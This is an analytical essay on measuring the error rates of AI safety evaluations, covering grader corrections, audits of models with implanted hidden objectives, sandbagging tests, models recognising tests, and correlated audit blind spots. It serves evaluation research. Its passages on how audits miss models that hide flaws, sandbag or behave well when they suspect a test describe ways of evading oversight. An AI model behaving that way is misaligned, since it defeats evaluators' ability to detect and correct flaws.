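Having people reread every flagged response removes the false flags but not the misses. With the *SARSteer* grader, about 1,800 of the 2,100 responses would remain unflagged. If people read 300 of those at random and found nothing harmful, the 1,800 could still include up to 16 harmful responses, at 95% confidence. An unacceptable model would produce about 21 in total, so a sample of 300 is too small to determine whether the model is acceptable.

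### Correcting a measured rate

When there are too many flags to reread, evaluators can correct the total. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard method in 1978, for medical screening tests. If θ is the true share of harmful responses, the grader flags a share

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does for model graders, gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

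θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the *SARSteer* grader flags 250 of 1,000 new responses. The corrected rate is (0.25 − 0.137)/0.847, or 13.3%, so nearly half of the flags are false.

The corrected rate needs an interval that accounts for uncertainty in the grader's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that adds up the variance from the new responses, the labelled harmful responses and the labelled harmless ones. In this example, the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 18%. An evaluator who treated the grader as perfect would report an interval of 22% to 28%, which does not overlap with the corrected one.

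About 60% of the variance comes from the 314 labelled harmless responses, so grading a million new responses instead of 1,000 would narrow the margin only from five percentage points to four. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing the labels, which here gives about nine harmless responses for every harmful one. Using that ratio with the same 500 labels would reduce the variance due to labelling by more than a quarter.

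The denominator of the formula, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is called Youden's J. It is also the total variation distance between the grader's verdicts on harmful and harmless responses, so the probability of a correct decision from a single verdict is (1 + J)/2. When J is close to zero, the grader is barely better than a coin toss, and dividing by J magnifies every error in the other numbers.

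*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same relation to test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. Suppose the limit is 10% and the *SARSteer* grader checks 10,000 responses. A model exactly at the limit would have 22.2% of its responses flagged. To keep the chance of passing such a model at 5%, the evaluators should pass only models with less than 19.2% of responses flagged, which corresponds to a harm rate of 6.5%. If they knew the grader's error rates exactly, they could pass models with a measured harm rate of up to 9.2%. Feng and colleagues call the power lost by not knowing these error rates exactly the "oracle gap". If the limit is 1%, the test is useless with this grader, because even a model that never produced a harmful response would pass only about 11% of the time.

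A model grader may not be worth using. Lee and colleagues give a condition for when it produces a more precise answer than using the same number of human labels directly as the evaluation. For a harm rate of 1%, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 99% on both to meet the condition. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, none of the seven graders they tested was accurate enough, although the stronger ones came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

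### Error rates that change with the responses

The Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the share of harmful responses changes between the labelled sample and the new data. But it assumes that the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and several studies have found that they change.

- *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested assistants with and without a memory of earlier tasks. The same grader wrongly flagged 35 of 772 safe responses without memory (4.5%) and 112 of 678 with it (16.5%).
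- Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had one model grade two others on biology questions. Its J was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for the other's. Using one model's error rates to correct both could reverse the comparison, so that the weaker model appeared better with high apparent confidence.
- *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety graders with human labels on responses to adversarial prompts. The graders were right 51% to 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Another grader had already flagged every response in the sample, so easy cases such as plain refusals were mostly missing, and the graders would do better on ordinary test results.

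Evaluators also can't assume which kind of error a grader will make more often. The *SARSteer* grader mostly overstated harm. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which measures whether models respect human rights, three of the four graders missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses, one of them up to twenty times as often, while the fourth flagged acceptable responses more often than it missed violations.

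The safest approach is to label a random sample of the tested model's responses to the same prompts used in the evaluation. Fiedler also recommends estimating J separately for each model before using one set of labels for several models.

### Positive controls

Even a perfect grader can only judge behaviour that appears during the evaluation. To find out how often an evaluation elicits a behaviour, evaluators run the evaluation on positive controls, which are usually models that developers have trained to have that behaviour.

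In Anthropic's 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, one team trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its training was scored and to conceal this objective. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. That is a detection rate of 75%, but with only four teams the exact 95% interval runs from 19% to 99%.

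Human teams cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents that can start afresh each time. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, a single agent solved the same audit in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many parallel agents raised this to 42%. These figures may be too favourable because the developers had also used this audit while building the agent. Another agent, which held hundreds of conversations to look for any concerning behaviour, found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours, a rate with an interval of 35% to 93%. A person still had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

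AuditBench is much larger, with 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each one from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Each behaviour has four models, which combine two ways of implanting it (example conversations or documents describing it) with two ways of training the model not to confess. An auditing agent running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses matched the hidden behaviour.

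| Models and tools | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| All models, chat only | 35.5% |
| All models, best additional tool | 58.0% |
| Easiest training method, average over tools | 51.3% |
| Hardest training method, average over tools | 22.2% |

On the hardest models, no additional tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A stronger agent would probably find more, but results differed between training methods, so quoting a single detection rate could be misleading.

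Detection rates differed even more between behaviours. With chat only, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. The 896 chat-only runs covered 14 behaviours, so someone predicting the detection rate for a similar behaviour has only 14 examples to go on. If the rates varied between behaviours with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, for instance, the margin on the average rate would be 17 points, however many times the agent audited each model. Treating all the runs as independent would give a margin of about three points.

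### Negative controls

Evaluators measure false alarms with a negative control, which is a model that does not have the behaviour. AuditBench has no negative control for its auditing agent. The agent always makes ten guesses, so it would name ten suspected behaviours even in a harmless model. Its detection rates therefore measure how well it identifies a behaviour it has been told to look for, but not the false-alarm rate of an audit meant to determine whether there is anything to find.

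Negative controls are rarer partly because they are harder to make. Developers who implant a behaviour can confirm that it is there, but they can't confirm that a model has no hidden behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues note that Llama has quirks of its own that their training did not remove. An agent that reported one of these would be right, but the benchmark would count the guess as wrong.

Negative controls are practical when the question is narrow. Anthropic tested another agent, which writes evaluations for a specified behaviour, on models with and without that behaviour. Its evaluations distinguished the two kinds of model in 88% of runs.

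The most informative example is a test for sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at AISI and elsewhere prepared two sandbagging models and three harmless ones, which a separate team had to tell apart.

| Stage | Sandbagging models caught | Harmless models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
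| Without training the models | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| With training allowed | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

In the first stage, the team suspected four of the five models, including all three harmless ones. It was confident that only one model was safe to deploy, and that model was sandbagging. Without the harmless models, the stage would have looked like a mediocre success, with a detection rate of 50%. The harmless models were unusually difficult because their makers had given some of them odd habits to attract suspicion. Taylor and colleagues say that the sample is too small to estimate detection rates. The exact interval is 29% to 100% for the false-alarm rate (three out of three) and 1% to 99% for the detection rate (one out of two).

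### Under-elicitation

Evaluators may fail to draw out an ability or behaviour that a model has, which is called under-elicitation. The miss rate therefore depends on the evaluation procedure as well as on the model. In AuditBench, the agent using chat alone detected one model's hidden scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With a better tool, it detected the same scepticism in 15 of 16.

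The measured rate also depends on which scenarios are used. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, an automated auditor tested each behaviour in several scenarios. The elicitation rate for unauthorised persistence was 0.3, but every positive result came from a single scenario. Without that scenario, the rate would have been zero.

Sandbagging is a deliberate form of the same problem. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, further training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Evaluators who only want to know whether a model has an ability should still use this training, because it lowers the miss rate. Those who want to know whether the model was sandbagging also need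 to know how much the training typically improves harmless models.

### Models that recognise a test

Models often recognise when they are being tested, and may behave better when they do. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), frontier models did much better than chance at distinguishing transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. Even the four open models in the study would rank the transcripts correctly about 80% of the time if given one of each kind.

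Measuring how often models notice a test during an actual evaluation is harder than asking them directly, as that experiment does. Developers usually count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test, and publish the result in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), the card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports a rate of about 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned this possibility significantly more often than earlier models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found an extremely low rate in its own tests.

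All of these figures are lower bounds, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5's awareness of evaluation and reasoning about being graded as "significant, and not always verbalized". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

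It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews conflicting results. Schoen and colleagues changed the rate of covert actions by adding or removing thoughts about being tested in a model's reasoning, while Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. Researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic made automated audits more realistic by giving the auditor material from real deployments. The share of realism comparisons that the audits won rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of cheating did not change significantly. This result is mildly reassuring about that kind of cheating, but it gives little information about a model that hides a serious flaw whenever it suspects a test.

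How much test recognition raises the miss rate depends on whether it varies from run to run. Suppose an evaluation has five runs, each with a 50% chance of drawing out a behaviour that the model has. If the model never recognises the test, the chance of missing the behaviour in all five runs is 3%. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the model recognises the test and behaves well. If that happens independently in each run, the miss rate rises to 12%. If the model instead recognises either all of the runs or none of them, the miss rate rises to 32%. Recognition is then a systematic uncertainty in the physics sense, and more runs cannot bring the miss rate below 30%.

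### What evaluators can estimate

Some of the quantities behind the two error rates can be measured, and others only bounded or assumed.

| Quantity | Available evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's error rates on this model's responses | Human labels on a random sample | Estimate |
| Detection rate on control models | Runs on models with the behaviour | Estimate |
| False-alarm rate on control models | Runs on models believed harmless | Upper bound if some have real flaws, otherwise an estimate |
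| How often the model recognises a test | Mentions in its reasoning | Lower bound |
| Detection rate on the model under test, if it has the behaviour | None before the behaviour is found | Assumption |

The last row is the most problematic. Developers implant a behaviour with a short burst of training on that behaviour alone. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the implanted behaviour may be easier to find than one that emerged gradually during ordinary training. It may also be harder to find than one that arose by accident, if a team trained the model specifically to defeat auditors. Kaur adds that if the model under test recognises evaluations, the detection rate on the control will overestimate the rate for that model.

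Evaluators can't tell from a clean result whether the detection rate measured on control models also holds for the model under test. Suppose the evaluation detects the behaviour in 80% of the control models that have it and has a false-alarm rate of 10%. Starting from even odds, a clean result lowers the probability of the behaviour to 18%. If the detection rate for the model under test is actually 30%, the same result lowers it only to 44%. If anything, a clean result is slight evidence for the lower detection rate, since an evaluation that misses the behaviour more often is more likely to produce one.

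Varied positive controls help somewhat. If the detection rate stays high across different behaviours and training methods, a high rate for the next model is more plausible. If it ranges from 22% to 51%, as it does between training methods in AuditBench, planners should carry that range through the calculation, as physicists do with an uncertain background.

### Stating an interval for each rate

For control models, the exact binomial interval is enough if the models differ enough to count as independent. The next table assumes that the evaluation detects the behaviour in 80% of the positive controls and raises a false alarm on 10% of the negative ones, so the estimated probability of a correct decision is 0.85 in every row. The worst-case value combines the lowest detection rate with the highest false-alarm rate.

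| Controls of each kind | 95% interval, detection rate | 95% interval, false-alarm rate | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% to 97% | 0.3% to 45% | 0.50 |
| 20 | 56% to 94% | 1% to 32% | 0.62 |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 5% to 18% | 0.77 |
| 400 | 76% to 84% | 7% to 13% | 0.81 |

With ten controls of each kind, the data are compatible with an evaluation no better than a coin toss. As with prompts, adding new models with different behaviours helps more than repeating the evaluation on the same ones. A collection of 56 models with 14 behaviours is large by current standards, and most evaluators cannot assemble enough controls to reach the bottom row of the table.

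If a model grader also contributes errors, the interval has to include the uncertainty in its error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to do this for a grader that classified pairs of reviewers' comments as similar or dissimilar. People had labelled 164 pairs, and the grader wrongly matched 3 of the 94 dissimilar ones, a rate of 3% with an exact interval of about 1% to 9%. The paper then applied the grader to 65,704 pairs. Each of 10,000 simulated repetitions drew new values for the sensitivity and specificity and a new sample of papers, then recalculated the corrected rate. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. Evaluators can use the same procedure for harm rates, but it assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for all the pairs.

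### Are such intervals too wide to use?

An evaluator might object that intervals like 19% to 99% are too wide to guide a decision. A developer has to release the model or hold it back, and a table of worst cases near 0.5 doesn't support either choice. Publishing such intervals could also make a careful evaluation look worse than a careless one that reports a single number.

Leaving the intervals out amounts to assuming zero error. If a developer reports "no concerning behaviour found" without a detection rate, readers may assume that the evaluation would have found any such behaviour. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build positive controls but that almost none publish the detection rate. Readers can seldom calculate an interval themselves. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful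 cases and trials. Kaur proposes a reporting template in which developers give the elicitation rate on a named positive control, and either an estimate of the rate on acceptable models or an upper bound on it.

Very wide intervals are useful if they reflect the real uncertainty, because they show that the developer needs more controls before relying on the result. A better criticism is that the intervals are too narrow, because they cover the uncertainty from testing a limited number of control models but not the possibility that the model under test is harder to audit than any of them. In the example with 20 controls of each kind, the worst-case value is 0.62. If the detection rate on the model under test were half that on the controls, which is roughly the difference between the easiest and hardest models in AuditBench, the value would fall to 0.48, no better than guessing. With 100 controls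 of each kind, it would fall from 0.77 to 0.59. Evaluators should therefore report the interval from the controls separately from the assumed loss of detection, so that readers who doubt the assumption can substitute their own.

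## Ranking several planned AI evaluations

Planners can still rank evaluations when the intervals for the error rates are wide, though the width can change the order. Suppose a developer will either release a model as it is or first add filters against a harmful behaviour, and is considering two hypothetical plans for testing it. One is the benchmark of 2,100 prompts, with an acceptable harm rate of 0.5% and an unacceptable rate of 1%. The other consists of five independent red-team campaigns. In each, experts have a 90% chance of eliciting the behaviour from an unacceptable model and a 10% chance of eliciting it from an acceptable one.

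Ranking the plans makes sense only if they answer the same question, so assume that "unacceptable" describes the same models in both.

### With known error rates

The benchmark's probability of a correct decision is 0.91, as calculated earlier. For the campaigns, the best rule is to call the model unacceptable if at least three of the five succeed. The false-alarm rate is then

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086.

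The miss rate is the same, so the probability of a correct decision is 0.991. The campaigns would lead to about one wrong decision in 117, and the benchmark to one in 11.

Five campaigns do better than 2,100 prompts because each campaign separates the two kinds of model sharply. Kaur calculates that one unsuccessful campaign provides as much evidence of safety as a clean result on roughly 4,400 prompts, if the goal is to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%.

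### With intervals for the error rates

Now suppose the benchmark's grader may falsely flag up to 0.5% of the prompts. An acceptable model could then receive 21 flags on average, half of them false. An unacceptable model would also average 21 if the grader made no false flags. The evaluators could not tell the two apart, so the worst-case value is 0.5. Adding prompts would not change this, because both totals would rise equally.

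This evaluation does poorly because the evaluators don't know the grader's false-flag rate. If they knew that it was exactly 0.5%, they would expect 21 flags from an acceptable model and 31.5 from an unacceptable one. They could raise the cut-off accordingly, and the probability of a correct decision would be about 0.85.

An audit of the grader might show that it falsely flags at most 0.1% of prompts. An acceptable model would then average at most 12.6 flags, and an unacceptable one at least 21. The best cut-off is 17 flags, which has a highest false-alarm rate of 13.6% and a highest miss rate of 16.2%, for a worst-case value of 0.85.

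The campaigns have an uncertain error rate too. Suppose their elicitation rate on an unacceptable model may be as low as 0.5. (Five successes in five campaigns against positive controls would support a lower limit of about 0.55.) The evaluators should then call the model unacceptable after two successes instead of three. With this rule, the false-alarm rate is 8.1%, the miss rate is at most 18.8%, and the worst-case value is 0.87, compared with 0.75 under the old rule. If the elicitation rate is really 0.9, however, the new rule has a value of 0.96, compared with 0.99 under the old rule.

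| Plan | Error rates as assumed | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, up to 0.5% false flags | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Benchmark, up to 0.1% false flags | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Five campaigns, elicitation rate 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.87 |

The campaigns still rank first, but their lead over the audited benchmark has almost disappeared. That lead also depends on the campaigns' 10% success rate against acceptable models, which is harder to measure. If that rate could be as high as 30%, the campaigns' worst-case value would fall to 0.67.

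### More trials or better calibration

Evaluators can spend money on more trials or on calibration, which means measuring the test's error rates. The table gives the benchmark's worst-case value for both kinds of spending, calculated with the square-root formula.

| Possible false flags | 2,100 prompts | 4,200 prompts | 8,400 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Up to 0.25% | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
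| Up to 0.1% | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| None | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.996 |

In the top row, money spent on prompts is wasted. Once the bound is 0.1%, doubling the benchmark's size helps more than removing the remaining doubt about the grader.

People could establish with 95% confidence that the grader flags at most 0.1% of harmless responses by labelling about 3,000 harmless responses, provided the grader had flagged none of them. Rereading the flagged responses takes much less work, because there would be only about 30 of them even if the model were unacceptable and the grader made as many false flags as it might. Evaluators should reread them whenever people can reliably recognise a false flag. Recognising one is harder for something like a chemistry protocol, where a specialist might need a day to judge whether the instructions work.

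For the campaigns, adding trials is the better option. Running ten campaigns instead of five would raise the worst-case value from 0.87 to 0.94. The evaluators could reach the same value with five campaigns by showing that the elicitation rate is at least 0.7, but this would take nine successes in nine campaigns against positive controls. Even if the true elicitation rate were 0.9, the chance of nine successes in a row would be only 39%. However, the developer can reuse the control results for later models, if those are similar enough to the controls.

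The two plans require different spending because the flag rates of acceptable and unacceptable models can overlap until the grader is calibrated, while the campaigns' success rates cannot overlap. More trials do not resolve an overlap, just as they do not resolve an uncertain background in a particle search. Planners can check for an overlap before they estimate any costs.

A related problem is how to divide a budget between accurate, expensive raters and cheaper, less accurate ones. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) reports that Angelopoulos and colleagues have derived an optimal policy for this, given the cost of each rating. Planners would still have to work out how the extra precision affects the error rates of their decision.

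### Adding running costs, prior odds and the cost of a miss

The worst-case values do not include the cost of running each plan. Suppose a false alarm delays the release by a month, which costs the developer $1 million, and take that loss as the unit. Running the benchmark costs $5,000, or 0.005. Auditing its grader costs another $30,000, for either 3,000 labels at $10 each or 30 specialist reviews at $1,000 each. The campaigns cost $20,000 each, for a total of $100,000, or 0.10.

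The table adds these costs to the expected loss from wrong decisions. "Equal stakes" means a 50% prior probability that the model is unacceptable, with a miss causing the same loss as a false alarm. "High stakes" means a 10% prior probability, with a miss causing 100 times the loss of a false alarm. Each entry uses the best cut-off for its column.

| Plan | Equal stakes, rates as assumed | Equal stakes, worst case | High stakes, rates as assumed | High stakes, worst case |
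|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, grader not audited | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Benchmark, grader audited | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Five campaigns | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| No test | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The audited benchmark and the campaigns are better than no test in every column. The unaudited benchmark is the best plan in one column and slightly worse than no test in two others. Auditing the benchmark lowers the probability of a correct decision by 0.03 if the grader was accurate all along, but raises it by 0.20 or more in the worst case.

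The order of the audited benchmark and the campaigns depends on how much the planners trust the elicitation rate. Changing the prior and the loss from a miss does not change the order. With the grader at its worst, the two plans tie at an elicitation rate of about 0.60 for equal stakes and 0.53 for high stakes. Both 0.7 and 0.9 are above these values, so people who disagree about which is the true rate can still agree to choose the campaigns.

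The stakes do affect the choice when the error rates are as assumed. With equal stakes, the campaigns prevent too few errors to justify their extra cost of $95,000 over the unaudited benchmark. With high stakes, they would be worth choosing even if they cost $370,000 more than the benchmark.

Planners should also consider running the tests in sequence. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with cheap tests and moving to more demanding ones if the results are inconclusive or suggest a higher risk. In the example, the developer could release the model if the benchmark gives at most 10 flags, add filters if it gives at least 22, and pay for the campaigns only if the count is in between. With equal stakes and the assumed error rates, the developer would need the campaigns about half the time. The probability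 of a correct decision would be 0.992, as good as with the campaigns alone, and the expected loss would be 0.065, lower than for any single plan in the table. This assumes the errors of the two tests are independent.

### Tests with the same blind spot

If the errors are not independent, choosing the best individual tests can produce a poor set. Suppose a developer can run only two of three tests. The first two are chat audits, in which an AI agent questions the model, and each has a miss rate of 20%. The third is a fine-tuning test, which briefly trains the model to bring out hidden behaviour and has a miss rate of 30%. All three have a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the developer acts if either chosen test reports a problem.

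Each chat audit is better than the fine-tuning test on its own. But suppose 15% of problem models recognise any chat audit and behave well throughout, so both audits miss them. Each audit also independently misses 5.9% of the remaining problem models, for a total miss rate of 20%. The fine-tuning test's misses are independent of the audits'.

| Tests used | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Probability of a correct decision |
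|---|---|---|---|
| One chat audit | 20% | 5% | 0.875 |
| Fine-tuning test | 30% | 5% | 0.825 |
| Both chat audits | 15.3% | 9.8% | 0.875 |
| One chat audit and the fine-tuning test | 6% | 9.8% | 0.921 |

Adding the second chat audit does not improve the score, because its false alarms offset the few extra problems it finds. Adding the weaker test instead improves the score considerably. A planner who assumed the two chat audits were independent would have predicted a miss rate of 4% and a score of 0.93 for them, and would have chosen the wrong pair.

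The calculation follows a model that engineers use for backup systems that fail together. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply it to audits of AI agents. If γ is the chance of a shared miss and q is each auditor's chance of missing independently otherwise, then k auditors all miss a fault with probability

γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ.

Adding auditors reduces only the second term. In the example, no number of chat audits can bring the miss rate below 15%. The beta factor, the proportion of an auditor's misses that are shared, is 15/20, or 75%. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume a beta factor of 90%, which they did not measure, for an auditing agent from the same model family as the model it audits.

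Removing shared components does not make misses independent. In a classic experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written independently to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later theory attributed this to some inputs being hard for everyone.

Different AI graders also make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate logically, for example whether one follows from the other, and scored them against the answers of 100 people per item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors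 would have produced less than one such item. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On another data set, the best model beat the majority by 6.5 percentage points.

Similarly, *SynthAVE* (2026) found that 21 combinations of models and prompts that checked labels for online shops were worth about 2.6 independent votes, although here the panel did beat every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so using different families helps only partly. *SynthAVE* and Kohli both studied graders, so the correlation between whole safety evaluations could be higher or lower.

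Evaluators can estimate it by running the candidate tests on the same positive controls and recording which controls each test misses. With 20 controls and miss rates of 20%, two independent tests would both miss about one control on average, whereas the two chat audits would both miss about three. Twenty controls are therefore enough to notice a serious blind spot, but not to measure it precisely. If there are only a few candidate tests, planners can then score every combination within budget instead of choosing tests by their individual scores.

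*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) similarly recommends that researchers prefer safety techniques whose failures are uncorrelated with those of leading techniques.

### Benchmarks scored by decision accuracy

AI developers already score some benchmarks by how often they lead to the right decision about training data, rather than about safety. Developers often train small models on several data sets, then train a large model on the data set that produced the best small model. In *DataDecide*, a project led by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how often this method picks the right data.

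They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 data sets, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. For each of the 300 pairs of data sets, they checked whether the data set that gave better results with small models also did so with the largest ones. They define decision accuracy as the share of pairs for which this was true. Like the probability of a correct decision, it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

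Results from models with 150 million parameters gave the right choice of data set in about 80% of pairs, judged by the average of ten benchmarks. Eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes did no better for the same amount of computing. Among the individual benchmarks, ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, gave reliable predictions with about 100,000 times less computing than the full-size target models needed. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were hardly better than guessing unless they came from the target models partway through training.

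In *Signal and Noise*, another Ai2 paper, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a low-compute way to predict which benchmarks have high decision accuracy. They define signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores, and noise as the variation in one model's score over the last steps of training, both divided by the average score. The ratio of signal to noise predicts decision accuracy well, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks, but neither measure does so alone. Particle physicists use the ratio of signal to background fluctuation in a similar way.

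Their results also support improving measurement before adding questions. When they kept only the 16 subjects of the MMLU knowledge test with the highest ratios, decision accuracy was 2.6 percentage points higher than with the full test. Half of the 20 subjects known to have many wrong answer keys were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Changing the scoring helped much more. Small models almost never give the exact answer to one set of mathematics problems, and decision accuracy on that set was 51%. It rose to 90% on the same problems when Heineman and colleagues instead measured the probability the models assigned to the correct answer.

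Safety evaluators cannot copy this method directly. Magnusson and colleagues could train the large models to see which data set was better, but evaluators have no equivalent way to check whether a model that passed a safety test has a hidden flaw. Control models are the closest substitute. Decision accuracy also treats both possible mistakes as equally bad, which is reasonable for choosing between two data sets but not for weighing the release of a dangerous model against the delay of a safe one. It counts a wrong choice between two nearly equal data sets as a full error, although that choice makes almost no difference. Finally, the small models had no incentive to underperform, whereas a model in a safety test might.

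### Methods for choosing evaluations

No publication from 2026 appears to rank planned safety evaluations by their probability of a correct decision. Mougan and colleagues come closest in purpose. After workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office, they asked in *Science* when a regulator may require an evaluation under the EU's AI Act. They proposed plotting each evaluation's effectiveness against its burden, which includes money, staff time and intrusion into the developer's business. Under their proposal, a regulator should reject any evaluation if a less burdensome one is at least as effective.

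Mougan and colleagues apply this to three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval is cheap and points the model to the relevant code, so failing it is informative, but passing it is only weak evidence of danger. BountyBench is more realistic and takes more work to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and seems to be the most expensive. They conclude that all three are useful, but their comparison is qualitative and gives no error rates or costs.

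They also argue that no single metric can capture how informative an evaluation is, because realism, sensitivity and rigour are different things. This is a fair objection to any ranking based only on the number of trials. But in a decision about release, a test's lack of realism matters because it leads the test to miss dangerous models or flag safe ones, so it belongs in the error rates. Nobody has measured how large this effect is for these three tests, so planners would have to use a range of values.

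Other recent methods judge evaluations by the decisions they support, but for different decisions:

- Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, asks how much of a benchmark evaluators must run to reach the same verdict on two AI agents as the full benchmark. Wrong verdicts in either direction must stay at or below 5%, and at most 25% of comparisons may remain unresolved. This takes 15% of the tasks for AppWorld but 90% for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. The full benchmark serves as the truth, so its own errors do not count.
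- Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, choose the next measurement by the false decisions it prevents and what it costs. In a materials example, acting on benchmark predictions alone gave a wrong decision for 20.3% of candidates. Measuring the relevant property for all but the clearest 2.5% reduced this to 0.13%, and was worthwhile if one measurement cost less than about a fifth of a wrong decision.
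- *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) spends a fixed budget on the comparisons that best settle whether people working with an AI system do better than either alone.

Mansouri and Arai's method would be the easiest to adapt to safety, because it already includes the price of each measurement. But it needs past cases where the correct decision is known.

### Allocating tests of dangerous capabilities

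A regulator or developer may also have to divide a budget between tests for different levels of danger. A 2024 model by Bova and colleagues was an early attempt to describe this problem mathematically. In the model, each level of danger has a test sensitivity, and the chance of failing to notice that an AI system has crossed a threshold is e^(−A), where A is the total sensitivity between the threshold and the system's true level.

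In one of their examples, the threshold is at level 5 and the model eventually reaches level 10. With a sensitivity of 0.5 throughout, A is 2.5 and the chance of missing the crossing is 8%. If the sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6 because nobody has built tests for more severe dangers, A drops to 0.9 and the chance rises to 41%. Bova and colleagues also found that testing only near the threshold gives evaluators a poor picture of the trend before a model reaches the threshold.

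The model assumes that tests never give false alarms, so it can't produce a probability of a correct decision. By its standard, a test that flagged every AI system above the threshold would be perfect, even if it also flagged most of those below. Nobody seems to have extended the model to include false alarms. Bova and colleagues did not apply it to real evaluations because they found it too hard to infer the sensitivities from published results.

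More recent work on allocation aims to find as many serious failures as possible. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tested an AI agent for airline customers in 70 scenarios, with 824 recorded trials. They gave each scenario an impact score from 1 for looking up information to 5 for an irreversible action. After every trial, their method updates the estimated chance of failure and favours scenarios where failures are likely and serious. With a budget of 50 trials, it found 86% of the impact-weighted failures it could have found with perfect foresight, compared with 25% for an equal division of trials. With 700 trials, the figures were almost 100% and 81%.

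This method is good for deciding what to repair but less suitable for deciding whether a model is acceptable. It is designed to find failures, so the number it finds cannot be compared with a cut-off calculated for randomly chosen prompts. An evaluator who needs to make both decisions could reserve part of the budget for a random sample.

The value of any allocation also depends on how often the developer can act on the results. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a company that received evaluation findings every two weeks but changed its deployed system only three times. Engineers may have had too little time to fix the problems found, although a policy of releasing changes in batches would produce the same pattern. If engineers' time was the limit, a more accurate evaluation would have helped little until the company could act on it.
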